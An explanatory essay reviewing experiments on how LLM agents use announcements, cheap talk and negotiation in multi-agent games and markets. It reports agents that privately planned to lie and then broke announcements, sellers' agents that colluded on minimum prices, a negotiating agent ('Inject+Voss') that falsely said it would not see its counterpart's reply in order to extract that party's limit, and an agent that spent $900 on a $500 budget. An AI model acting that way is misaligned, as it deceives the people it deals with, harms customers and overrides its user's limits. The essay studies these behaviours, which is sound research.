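Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested what three language models do with announcements in groups of five. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each round had four steps:

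1. Each agent privately wrote down the action it intended, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
2. The agents announced their actions in a fixed order, and each saw the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and chose its real action.
4. The agents learned everyone's actions and payoffs, then rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings went into the next round's planning prompt.

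There were 126 combinations of game, models and speaking order, with 20 games of ten rounds for each. The prompts told agents to maximise their own outcome and didn't explain whether announcements were binding.

The most revealing of the six games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. A cheap meal is worth 5 and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. A diner gains 3.8 by choosing the expensive meal, whatever the others order, because the other four pay most of the extra cost. But everyone gets 3 if all order cheap meals and only 2 if all order expensive ones.

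The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were copies of one model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar (going pays only if fewer than half go) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons (overfishing leaves everyone with nothing) | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (at least one agent must give up a small gain) | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
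| Public goods (agents can free-ride on a shared fund) | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link (the reward depends on the lowest effort) | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The rates run from 0% for Claude to 98.6% for Llama, though Shi and colleagues attribute the whole range to a single model. Their broader point still holds, because every model's rate varied by more than 60 percentage points between games. As the theory would suggest, agents were on average most honest in the weakest-link game, where an agent that expects everyone else to make a high effort wants to do the same.

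However, agents can break their announcements in ways that help the group. In the diner's dilemma, the GPT agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, which got them 2 each. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and averaged 2.99, almost the most that a group can get. Although they were all cooperating, they rated each other's trustworthiness at 1.07 on average, close to the lowest possible score.

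Agents can be honest without cooperating. In the public goods game, both GPT and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and very few in the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with 7.50 if everyone contributed everything. GPT's ended at 5.03, about what agents get if nobody contributes, because by then it was mostly announcing that it would free-ride and then doing so.

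When an agent broke its announcement, its private plan had usually already listed one action to announce and another to take. This was true of about 79% of broken announcements across all the single-model groups, and over 90% in the games with the most broken announcements, such as the diner's dilemma for GPT and Llama. GPT in the volunteer's dilemma was an exception, at 4.5%. It usually announced what it planned and changed its mind after hearing the others, which looks more like a response to new information than a planned lie.

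Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan is text the model generated, so it may not reflect how the model chose its action. The prompt for the final choice also reminded each agent of its private plan, which probably made agents more likely to follow it. The experiment shows that models will write down a plan to mislead and then carry it out, but the exact rates may depend on asking the models for a plan.

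### One Llama agent among four others

Shi and colleagues also mixed models. The results for the diner's dilemma, with the odd agent out announcing first, were:

| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's average payoff | Average payoff of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
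| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Letting Llama announce last, after it had heard everyone else, lowered its average to −0.10 among Claude agents and 0.23 among GPT agents.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models interpret announcements. Llama behaves as if announcements were binding, so it orders a cheap meal when the others announce cheap meals. GPT and Claude behave as if announcements were non-binding, and order expensive meals whatever anyone says. On this account, the models interpret promises differently, much as a utilitarian and an egalitarian interpret fairness differently.

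The payoffs are reliable, but other results in the same paper fit this explanation poorly. If the Claude agents always ordered expensive meals, an average of 0.02 means that Llama ordered a cheap one in about half of the rounds. Yet the Claude agents' deception rate in those groups was only 14%, so they must have announced most of their expensive orders, and Llama kept cooperating with agents that had told it they wouldn't. The GPT agents had a deception rate of 79%, but Llama cooperated with them in only about 31% of rounds and lost less.

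Llama's behaviour with its own copies is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it treats announcements as binding. If five Llama agents had believed and followed each other's announcements, they would have expected everyone to place expensive orders, and they would have been unlikely to give each other such low trust scores. A direct measure of how often orders matched announcements doesn't support the idea either. When Llama was alone among Claude agents and announced first, its orders matched their announcements 55% of the time, while theirs matched its announcement 80% of the time. This measure can't distinguish following an announcement from making the same choice independently. Llama may simply cooperate more than the other two models in this game, with or without promises.

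When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, however, Llama earned more than GPT (4.38 versus 1.53). Those payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered cheap meals about 90% of the time, although five GPT agents playing together always ordered expensive ones. Shi and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it is a reason not to assume that Llama loses in every mixed group.

The gaps were small in two games, never exceeding 0.38 in the weakest-link game or 0.45 in the public goods game. Shi and colleagues also describe the El Farol gaps as small, but their full results include one of 8.5, from a Claude agent that announced last in a group with four Llama agents. Llama agents nearly always stay at home in this game, so Claude had the bar almost to itself and earned 8.55 a round. The Llama agents averaged 0.04, about the same as in groups of their own, so a large gap doesn't always mean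 that one agent took something from another.

Claude and GPT earned the same in the diner's dilemma because both ordered expensive meals. Shi and colleagues report that these mixed groups began by promising cheap meals but were truthfully announcing expensive orders by the fourth round, while trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. This fits the deception rates over the whole game in groups with one GPT agent, which were 21% for GPT and 10% for Claude. It doesn't fit the rates in groups with one Claude agent, which were 44% for Claude and 66% for GPT. Agents in both kinds of group kept earning 2, so even if the lying stopped, cooperation didn't follow.

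### Does talking make play steadier?

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a much more favourable effect. The study used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each model played against itself for ten rounds, without being told how many there would be. In half of the games, each agent first sent a one-sentence message, written before it saw the other's.

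The agents played four two-move games built from payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to Harmony, in which cooperating is each agent's best move whatever the other does. Each game appeared in six settings, such as business or international relations. The experiment had 100 pairs per combination, or 19,200 in total.

Agents changed their move in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became reliably steadier and 5 less steady, all five in social or team settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated from 42% to 72%, and the average payoff from 2.34 to 2.74.

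The reduction in switching comes mainly from two models that played very strangely without messages. About 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their move every round, even in Harmony, where there is no reason to. In Harmony and another of the games, most of the pairs that alternated perfectly changed together, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. Two tit-for-tat players would never do this, so the switching wasn't a cycle of retaliation between reciprocators. Messages reduced switching by 83 points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only by 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

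It is also unclear how much the messages' content mattered. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the latest message with unrelated facts, such as that grass is green. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced predicted switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and the unrelated facts reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated facts worked slightly better than the real message. The latest message had almost no effect of its own on Gemma or Granite, so most of Granite's improvement probably came from the conversation as a whole.

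The models' responses to a message depended on what the partner had just done. When a partner announced that it would put its own score first instead of seeking mutual benefit, Gemma's predicted switching rose by 12 points if the partner had just played the move that counts as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and fell by 24 points if it had just played the other move. Judging whether a promise is believable requires at least considering the partner's recent behavior in this way.

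The two experiments are compatible because Shi and colleagues measured whether actions matched announcements, while Lorè and colleagues measured whether an agent repeated its previous action. A GPT agent that promised a cheap meal in every round but always ordered an expensive one would be perfectly steady while breaking every promise. Anthropic observed a different harmful kind of steadiness in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where the agents all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and badly reduced their rewards.

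Shi and colleagues had no games without announcements, so their results can't show whether talking made the groups better or worse off. Lorè and colleagues did include silent games, but unlike Shi and colleagues, they only paired copies of the same model and didn't check who kept their promises. The improvement they found is decent evidence that messages can help small models cooperate with copies of themselves, but little evidence about two different models, one of which may be willing to lie.

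### Detecting a partner that lies

In a two-player game with visible moves, an agent can catch a broken promise at the end of the round, but lies about facts are harder to catch. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

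Newer Claude models did better. As the liar lied more often, the share of correct route choices stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. The test is fairly easy, because three honest scouts can expose the liar. In the supply example, by contrast, agent 1 can rely only on what agent 2 says about how many parts its principal needs, and may never learn the true number.

More suspicion isn't a general solution. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, and the facts they all shared favoured the wrong one. For the group to choose correctly, an agent had to reveal what it alone knew, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%, though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent that distrusts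 every surprising message would avoid some liars, but it would also dismiss a sincere egalitarian who explains why it is about to defect.

### When the agents' cooperation hurts someone else

Helping agents cooperate isn't enough to make communication a success, as Anthropic's pricing game shows. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

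This is the kind of reciprocity that the first view describes. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price, split the customers equally, and earn a total profit of M per round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others gets almost all of M once, and then nothing, because a price war follows. Keeping the agreement is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ), so a seller keeps it if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. The calculation is the same as for any other repeated dilemma, but here defecting means undercutting, which customers want.

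Taking away the private channel didn't stop the agents from matching each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them. This might be tacit reciprocity, in which each seller keeps its price up because it can see the others doing so. But copies of one model with identical costs might also choose the same price independently. One could test this by replacing one seller with a script that cuts its price and seeing whether the others punish it.

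The welfare functions discussed earlier have the same flaw, because they count only the payoffs of the agents in the game. A high price that gives the sellers equal profits would score well on all of them. If the customers are counted too, the sum of payoffs no longer favours the high price, because the sellers' gains come from the customers and some customers stop buying. Whether communication between agents is good therefore depends partly on whom their agreement harms. Three coding agents that agree to stop sabotaging each other may use the same skills as eight sellers that agree on a minimum price. Since the sellers coordinated without a private channel, someone protecting the customers would need to watch the prices as well as the messages.

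### What happens if an agent punishes broken promises

A natural response to deception is to punish broken promises as well as harmful acts. Suppose both agents in the example game announce each move before making it. A strict agent punishes any defection and any move that differs from the announcement, while an ordinary reciprocator responds only to the moves.

| Announced | Done | Ordinary reciprocator | Strict reciprocator |
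|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Cooperate | Defect | Punishes | Punishes |
| Defect | Defect | Punishes | Punishes |
| Defect | Cooperate | Cooperates | Punishes |

Strict and ordinary reciprocators differ only in the last row. Both punish every lie that hurts them, but a strict reciprocator also punishes a partner that threatens to defect and then cooperates. The Llama agents kept doing this to each other in the diner's dilemma. If two ordinary tit-for-tat players made such threats and then cooperated, they would get 3 and 2 in every round of the example game. If both were strict, each would treat the first round as a breach, defect in the second, and keep defecting, so they would get 1 each from then on.

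Strictness also lowers the scores of agents that never mean to deceive. Between ordinary tit-for-tat players, a mistaken act of cooperation can end a feud. But if the agent had honestly announced that it would retaliate, cooperating by mistake contradicts the announcement, and a strict partner punishes it. The feud would end only if a garbled announcement and a mistaken move happened in the same round. Two strict tit-for-tat players therefore end up defecting almost all the time, however rare mistakes are. Mistakes had reduced their averages to 2.25 and 1.75 under ordinary tit-for-tat, and strictness reduces them to about 1 each.

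Announcements are more useful if agents respond to them before the announced defection happens. Suppose agent 1 defects in any round for which agent 2 has announced a defection. Agent 2 then gets 1 from honest defection, less than the 2 it would get from cooperation, so agent 1 needs no further punishment to deter it. Agent 2 can gain only by promising to cooperate and then defecting, which earns it 2 more than cooperating would. The earlier deterrent still works against such lies if three rounds of mutual defection follow each one and δ is at least about 0.81.

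This can also contain a dispute about fairness. Suppose an egalitarian agent 2 announces that it will take a free defection every fifth round. A utilitarian agent 1 refuses by defecting in the same round, and both then treat the matter as closed and return to cooperation. Agent 1 averages 2.6 and agent 2 averages 1.8, compared with 1 each in the silent feud. Agent 2 has a reason to drop the claim, since it would then average 2. If agent 1 accepts the claim instead, both average 2.4. The remaining danger is that agent 2 treats the refusal as an offence and retaliates, which restarts the feud.

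In other games, a broken promise can do harm that isn't visible in the move itself. If agent 1 announces Bach and goes to Stravinsky, agent 2 ends up alone at Bach because it relied on the announcement. It makes sense to punish such a lie, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter it. In a single round of the example game, an outside penalty for broken promises would have to exceed 2, the amount either agent gains by breaking a promise to a cooperator. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied messages about facts when some lies reduce the sender's payoff, and found that the model comes arbitrarily close to ordinary cheap talk as that reduction shrinks.

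Agents must also agree on what counts as a broken promise. "I plan to cooperate" might be a commitment or only a forecast that the speaker can revise after hearing from the others. GPT's changes of mind in the volunteer's dilemma are lies if it was making commitments, but ordinary updates if it was making forecasts. If agent 1 punishes agent 2 for such a change and agent 2 thinks it did nothing wrong, they could start the same kind of feud as a utilitarian and an egalitarian, but over what the statement meant.

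### Would shared rules for messages remove the mismatch?

If models lose money because they read announcements differently, a sentence in the prompt explaining what announcements mean might prevent the losses. Shi and colleagues suggest testing such instructions, along with penalties for broken announcements. The best place to start is the group with one Llama agent and four Claude agents in the diner's dilemma, because the gap there was large and the rival explanation predicts a different result.

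| Change to the experiment | If the gap comes from different readings | If Llama simply cooperates more |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements at all | The gap shrinks | The gap stays |
| All agents learn that announcements are only forecasts | Llama relies on them less and the gap shrinks | The gap stays |
| All agents learn that announcements are promises | Claude announces its real order, Llama matches it and the gap shrinks | Llama still orders cheap meals and the gap stays |
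| Four scripted diners make random announcements and always order expensive meals | Llama's orders follow the announcements, at least at first | Llama's orders don't depend on the announcements |

The silent games matter most. If Llama still earned about 2.6 less than the Claude agents without any announcements, no rule about messages could remove the gap. The scripted diners would then show whether Llama uses announcements at all. Researchers should also tell one model that announcements are promises and the other that they are forecasts. If that created a gap between models that normally earn the same, such as Claude and GPT, it would show that different readings can cause a gap, even if they don't cause Llama's.

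Results from these tests have to include total payoffs as well as gaps. A shared rule that taught Llama to order expensive meals would close the gap, but leave each of the five agents with a payoff of 2 instead of a possible 3. Even a fine for breaking announcements wouldn't get them to 3, because an agent can avoid the fine by honestly announcing an expensive meal. They would do better with a rule that let them make conditional promises, such as ordering a cheap meal if all the others commit to the same, and that penalized breaking a promise by more than the 3.8 gained from it. Each agent could then commit without the risk of being the only one to keep its word.

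## What happens when agents negotiate and trade with private payoffs?

In a negotiation, each agent usually knows only its own payoffs and often has a reason to hide them. For instance, a buyer's agent doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller won't reveal it. This makes it harder to say whether agents should be accommodating or tough. An accommodating agent does well if its partners return its concessions and badly if they don't. A tough agent may get better terms but risks getting no deal.

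### Limits and priorities the other side can't see

An agent's reservation value is the worst deal it should accept, and it mostly depends on what the agent could get elsewhere. Suppose a used-furniture store would pay the owner of a chair $40 for it and sells similar chairs for $120. The owner shouldn't sell for less than $40, and a buyer shouldn't pay more than $120. The prices in between are the zone of possible agreement. At a price of $80, each side gains $40. If they reach an impasse, ending the negotiation without a deal, they miss out on a combined gain of $80. But an impasse is sometimes the right outcome. If the store sold similar chairs for $30, the buyer shouldn't pay more than that, so there would be no zone of possible agreement.

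When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. With several issues, both sides can gain if each gives way on what matters less to it. Negotiators call this logrolling. Suppose agent 1 is buying parts from agent 2, and they must agree on a delivery date and a payment date.

| | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting its way on delivery | 8 | 2 |
| Getting its way on payment | 2 | 8 |

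If agent 1 gets its way on delivery and agent 2 on payment, each gets 8 points. But suppose each assumes the other shares its priorities. Agent 1 thinks that getting its way on delivery would leave agent 2 with only 2 points, and agent 2 thinks the same about payment and agent 1. They settle both issues halfway and get 5 points each, so each loses 3 points by misreading the other. If each had an outside offer worth 6, both would reject the halfway deal and might conclude that no good deal existed.

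Matching concessions can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose both agents start by demanding everything, and agent 1 then moves halfway on delivery. Agent 1 loses four points by doing this, but agent 2 gains only one. Agent 2 then gives up one point in return by moving an eighth of the way on payment, and believes it has matched the concession. But agent 1 gains only a quarter of a point from that move.

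The agents could solve this by telling each other their true priorities, but an agent can gain by lying. If agent 1 convinces agent 2 that payment matters greatly to agent 1, it might get its way on delivery and on half of the payment issue. Agent 1 would then have 9 points and agent 2 would have 4, for a total of 13 instead of 16.

Researchers were working on these problems long before language models. *Agent-based persuasion model with concessions dependent on emotion and time beliefs* describes an agent's rule for making concessions as the field's central focus. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025) report that learning the other side's reservation value was one of the main challenges in the 2024 edition of a long-running competition for negotiating programs.

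### 180,000 negotiations between submitted agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) reports the largest test with language models. The test was modelled on Axelrod's tournaments, but its 278 participants submitted written instructions instead of programs. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each round, every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

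The organisers judged agents on how much they gained for themselves, how much both sides gained together in the contract negotiations, how their counterparts rated the experience, and how few messages they needed. An impasse counted as a gain of zero in the price negotiations and gave each side 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in the contract negotiations.

GPT-4.5 also scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pushing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. The table shows the estimated effects multiplied by 60, the difference between an agent that scores 80 and one that scores 20.

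| Negotiation | Ended in a deal | Average result per agent | Warmer agent, all negotiations | Warmer agent, deals only | More dominant agent, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | $37 | +$7 | −$7 | No clear effect |
| Used chair | 68% | $28 | +$4 | No clear effect | +$5 |
| Employment contract | 69% | 1,634 points | +134 | −40 | +34 |
| Rental contract | 63% | 1,900 points | +271 | −107 | No clear effect |

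Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they tended to get slightly worse terms in each. For the rental contract, the estimates imply that the warmer agent's deal rate was roughly 14 percentage points higher. Dominant agents got better terms in some of the negotiations, but when impasses were counted, they had a clear advantage of about $4 in the chair sale only.

Good contract negotiators also differed from bad ones mainly in how often they reached an impasse. A completed rental deal was worth about 5,500 points to the two sides combined, while an impasse was worth only 1,000. The total value of completed deals varied little, and neither warmth nor dominance changed it much. So the agents lost far more by failing to agree than by agreeing to poor trades.

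These effects are real but small. Warmth and dominance together explain at most about 1% of the variation in what agents earned across negotiations. Participants also chose how warm to make their agents, so warm instructions may have been better in other ways. One agent, called Loser, scored zero on both traits and was instructed only to be the worst negotiator possible. Entries like that make coldness look worse than it is. A cleaner test would add friendly language to half the copies of each prompt and leave the rest unchanged.

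### Walking away as punishment

The most ruthless agent in the competition, called The Art of the Deal, was instructed to lie, threaten and make extreme demands. According to the university's press release, carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), other agents routinely walked away rather than tolerate its tactics, so it struggled to gain much. This sounds like reciprocal punishment, in which agents give up a deal to penalize a hostile partner.

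Vaccaro and colleagues print only one negotiation by this agent, and it has a simpler explanation. The agent was selling the chair to another called Adaptive Tit-for-Tat Bot. The seller asked for $150, came down to $140 and refused to go lower. The buyer offered $100, then $125, then $120, and finally left to buy a chair from the store for $120. Paying $140 would have cost it $20 more than the store, so a buyer indifferent to insults would have left too. It was the seller that gave up a good deal, by turning down $125 for a chair that the store would have bought for $40.

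Walking away is a punishment only if the agent rejects an offer better than its alternative. If the seller's final price had been $110, leaving would have cost the buyer $10 and the seller $70. An experiment could test whether agents punish rudeness by having a scripted seller make a final offer of $110 in every negotiation, politely in half of them and rudely in the other half. If agents rejected the rude offers more often, they would be giving up $10 each time to punish the seller's rudeness.

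In a one-off negotiation, such a punishment can't earn the agent anything later. The agents in the competition had no memory of earlier negotiations, even when they met the same opponent again in the other role, so the results can't show whether refusing bad treatment teaches a partner to behave better. Agents could still reciprocate within a single negotiation, because a chair negotiation lasted about ten messages and a rental negotiation about twenty, long enough to answer one concession with another. But the published analysis compares agents' styles and results, and doesn't measure whether each concession followed one from the other side.

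### Matching concessions or holding firm

Two agents that match each other's concessions dollar for dollar meet halfway between their opening offers. This rewards extreme openings. If the seller opens at $150 and the buyer at $100, they meet at $125, which is more than the store charges.

An agent that holds firm avoids this but risks demanding more than the other side can accept. Suppose the seller's limit is $40 and it knows only that the buyer's limit lies between $40 and $120, with every amount equally likely. Its best fixed price is $80. It sells half the time and gains $40 from each sale, so its average gain is $20. If both sides instead revealed their true limits and split the difference, the seller would still average $20, and the buyer's average gain would rise from $10 to $20 because every negotiation would end in a deal.

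The buyer has a reason to lie about its limit. A buyer with a limit of $120 pays $80 if it is honest, but only $50 if it convinces the seller that its limit is $60. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private limits and it isn't certain that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can secure every worthwhile deal. Some impasses therefore happen because the limits are private, and don't show that either agent was hostile or incompetent.

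Vaccaro and colleagues print six chair sales, which give some idea of how the negotiations went. They chose these sales as illustrations, so we can infer little about averages from them.

| Seller | Warmth, dominance | Result | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95, 20 | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95, 85 | $126 and a small cushion | $86 | −$6, plus the cushion |
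| The Art of the Deal | 0, 100 | Impasse | 0 | 0 |
| Loser | 0, 0 | Impasse | 0 | 0 |
| NegoMate | Not given | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| Inject+Voss | Not given | $120 | $80 | 0 |

In both impasses, the seller barely changed its price. Loser asked for $200 throughout, although its instructions scored zero for dominance, so the scores don't always match how stubbornly an agent negotiates.

Inject+Voss was tough in a different way. It asked its counterpart to list three offers, ending with its best, and falsely claimed that it wouldn't see the answer. The buyer in the table listed $120 as its best offer, and the seller accepted it. Once an agent knows the other side's limit, it can demand nearly all of the gain without risking an impasse. Inject+Voss came second in the competition for value claimed, but in the bottom 12% for how its counterparts rated the experience.

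The buyers were careless with this information even without a trick, mentioning the store's $120 price unprompted in all six sales. In Mr. Nice Guy's sale, the seller asked for $100, and the buyer asked for a price closer to $120. The seller then cut its price to $90. These agents clearly had trouble telling whether a higher or lower price was better for them, so their results may not hold for better negotiators.

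The instructions for NegoMate, the overall winner, required it to work out its objectives, its limit and the other side's likely priorities before it replied, and to hide this analysis from its counterpart. Its approach was neither simply tough nor simply accommodating. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations and received the second-highest ratings from its counterparts. This fits the two-issue example, in which an agent that understands what the other wants can provide it at little loss to itself.

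### Agents that bought and sold for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents by having them trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The company ran the same market four times in parallel, but the employees exchanged goods from only one run. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

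In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when the seller's agent was Opus and $38 when it was Haiku.

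People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic didn't count failed negotiations, but the closest measure is the chance that a listed item sold. That chance was about 7 percentage points higher with an Opus seller, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The participants hardly noticed any of this, and gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This is a problem for the first view, because reciprocity protects an agent only if someone notices that the agent is getting a bad deal. A principal who thinks $38 is a fair price for a bicycle has no reason to retaliate or look for a better agent.

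Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they asked for higher prices to begin with. Aggressive buyers paid about the same as other buyers, but that estimate is imprecise. It is roughly consistent with a saving of $3 per item, so it doesn't contradict the small advantage that dominant agents had in the chair sale.

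Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* also reports that weaker agents cost their users money, though only about 2% in simulated retail purchases. More seriously, agents sometimes ignored their users' limits. One agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone bought one for $900. An agent that doesn't respect its own reservation value will reach fewer impasses, but some of its deals will leave its user worse off than no deal would.

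The evidence about privacy itself is weaker. *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, the warehouse company Mecalux's summary of academic research on suppliers and buyers, reports that language models negotiate less efficiently when costs are hidden and tend to accept less profitable deals.

### Would warmth work against tougher agents?

Warm agents may have won the competition only because developers train current models to be agreeable. This explanation has some merit, since every agent used the same small model. If friendly language makes that model more willing to accept a deal, a friendly agent will close more deals for reasons mostly unrelated to its offers. An agent that cared only about its principal's payoff would ignore the friendliness and judge the price.

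If an agent's partners never rejected a worthwhile offer, warmth could no longer help the agent by preventing impasses and would affect only the terms of the deal. In completed rental deals, the warmer agent earned 107 points less and its counterpart earned about that much more, so against such partners warmth might only lower an agent's score. This is a rough guide, because the negotiations that ended in a deal may have differed from the others in more than the agents' warmth.

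However, agreeableness helps both warm and tough negotiators, because agreeable models respond badly to rudeness but also give in easily. Training future agents to be less agreeable could remove either effect. If they stopped giving in, tough agents like The Art of the Deal would do even worse than they did in the competition.

Newer agents may also negotiate much better. *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* claims that its agents outperform trained business students, although that claim comes from the people who built the agents. The simplest way to settle this would be to rerun the 197 final prompts on several newer models and add scripted partners that accept any offer better than their alternative. If warm agents still earned more against the scripts, the agreeableness of present models couldn't explain their advantage.

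Participants who entered both rounds saw how their first agents had performed, and on average made their second agents less warm and more dominant. So even if warmth improves an agent's results, competition between principals won't necessarily produce warm agents.

### Repeated deals between known partners

Vaccaro and colleagues list the lack of repeated negotiations as a limitation of their work. In *Project Deal*, two agents could trade more than once, but Anthropic analysed prices and models instead of how one deal affected the next. So there is no good evidence here on how repeated dealing affects prices or impasses.

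In theory, repeated trading changes what a buyer can gain by refusing an offer. Suppose the same seller offers a buyer a chair every week for $110, and the buyer could get one elsewhere for $120. In a single negotiation, the buyer would lose $10 by refusing and gain nothing. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, accepting every week is worth $100 in total. But if refusing for a while permanently lowers the price to $80, the buyer then saves $40 a week, which is worth $400 when the lower price starts. The buyer could refuse for up to 13 weeks and still gain more than by accepting $110 every week.

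Because limits are private, the seller can't tell whether a buyer that refuses is protesting against the price, has found a cheaper store or is bluffing. If the seller assumes it's a bluff and keeps its price, the two lose a combined $80 every week. Repetition also gives agents a new reason to hide their limits. A buyer that pays $110 once shows the seller that it can afford that price, so it might refuse a good offer early on to avoid high prices later. Repeated dealing could therefore cause more impasses at first, even between two agents willing to cooperate.

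An experiment could have pairs of agents from different developers negotiate a long series of deals, with no known end and with limits that change occasionally. Some pairs would keep a record of their past dealings, and others would meet as strangers each time. On the first view, the pairs with a record should reach fewer impasses, and a concession in one deal should make a concession in the next more likely. On the second, a refusal should lead to a tougher opening offer next time, and impasses should be concentrated in particular pairs. If the third view is right, letting agents disclose their priorities through a trusted third party should resolve many of those impasses. Researchers could also check the record to see whether a warm agent's partners return its concessions or learn to open with a higher demand.
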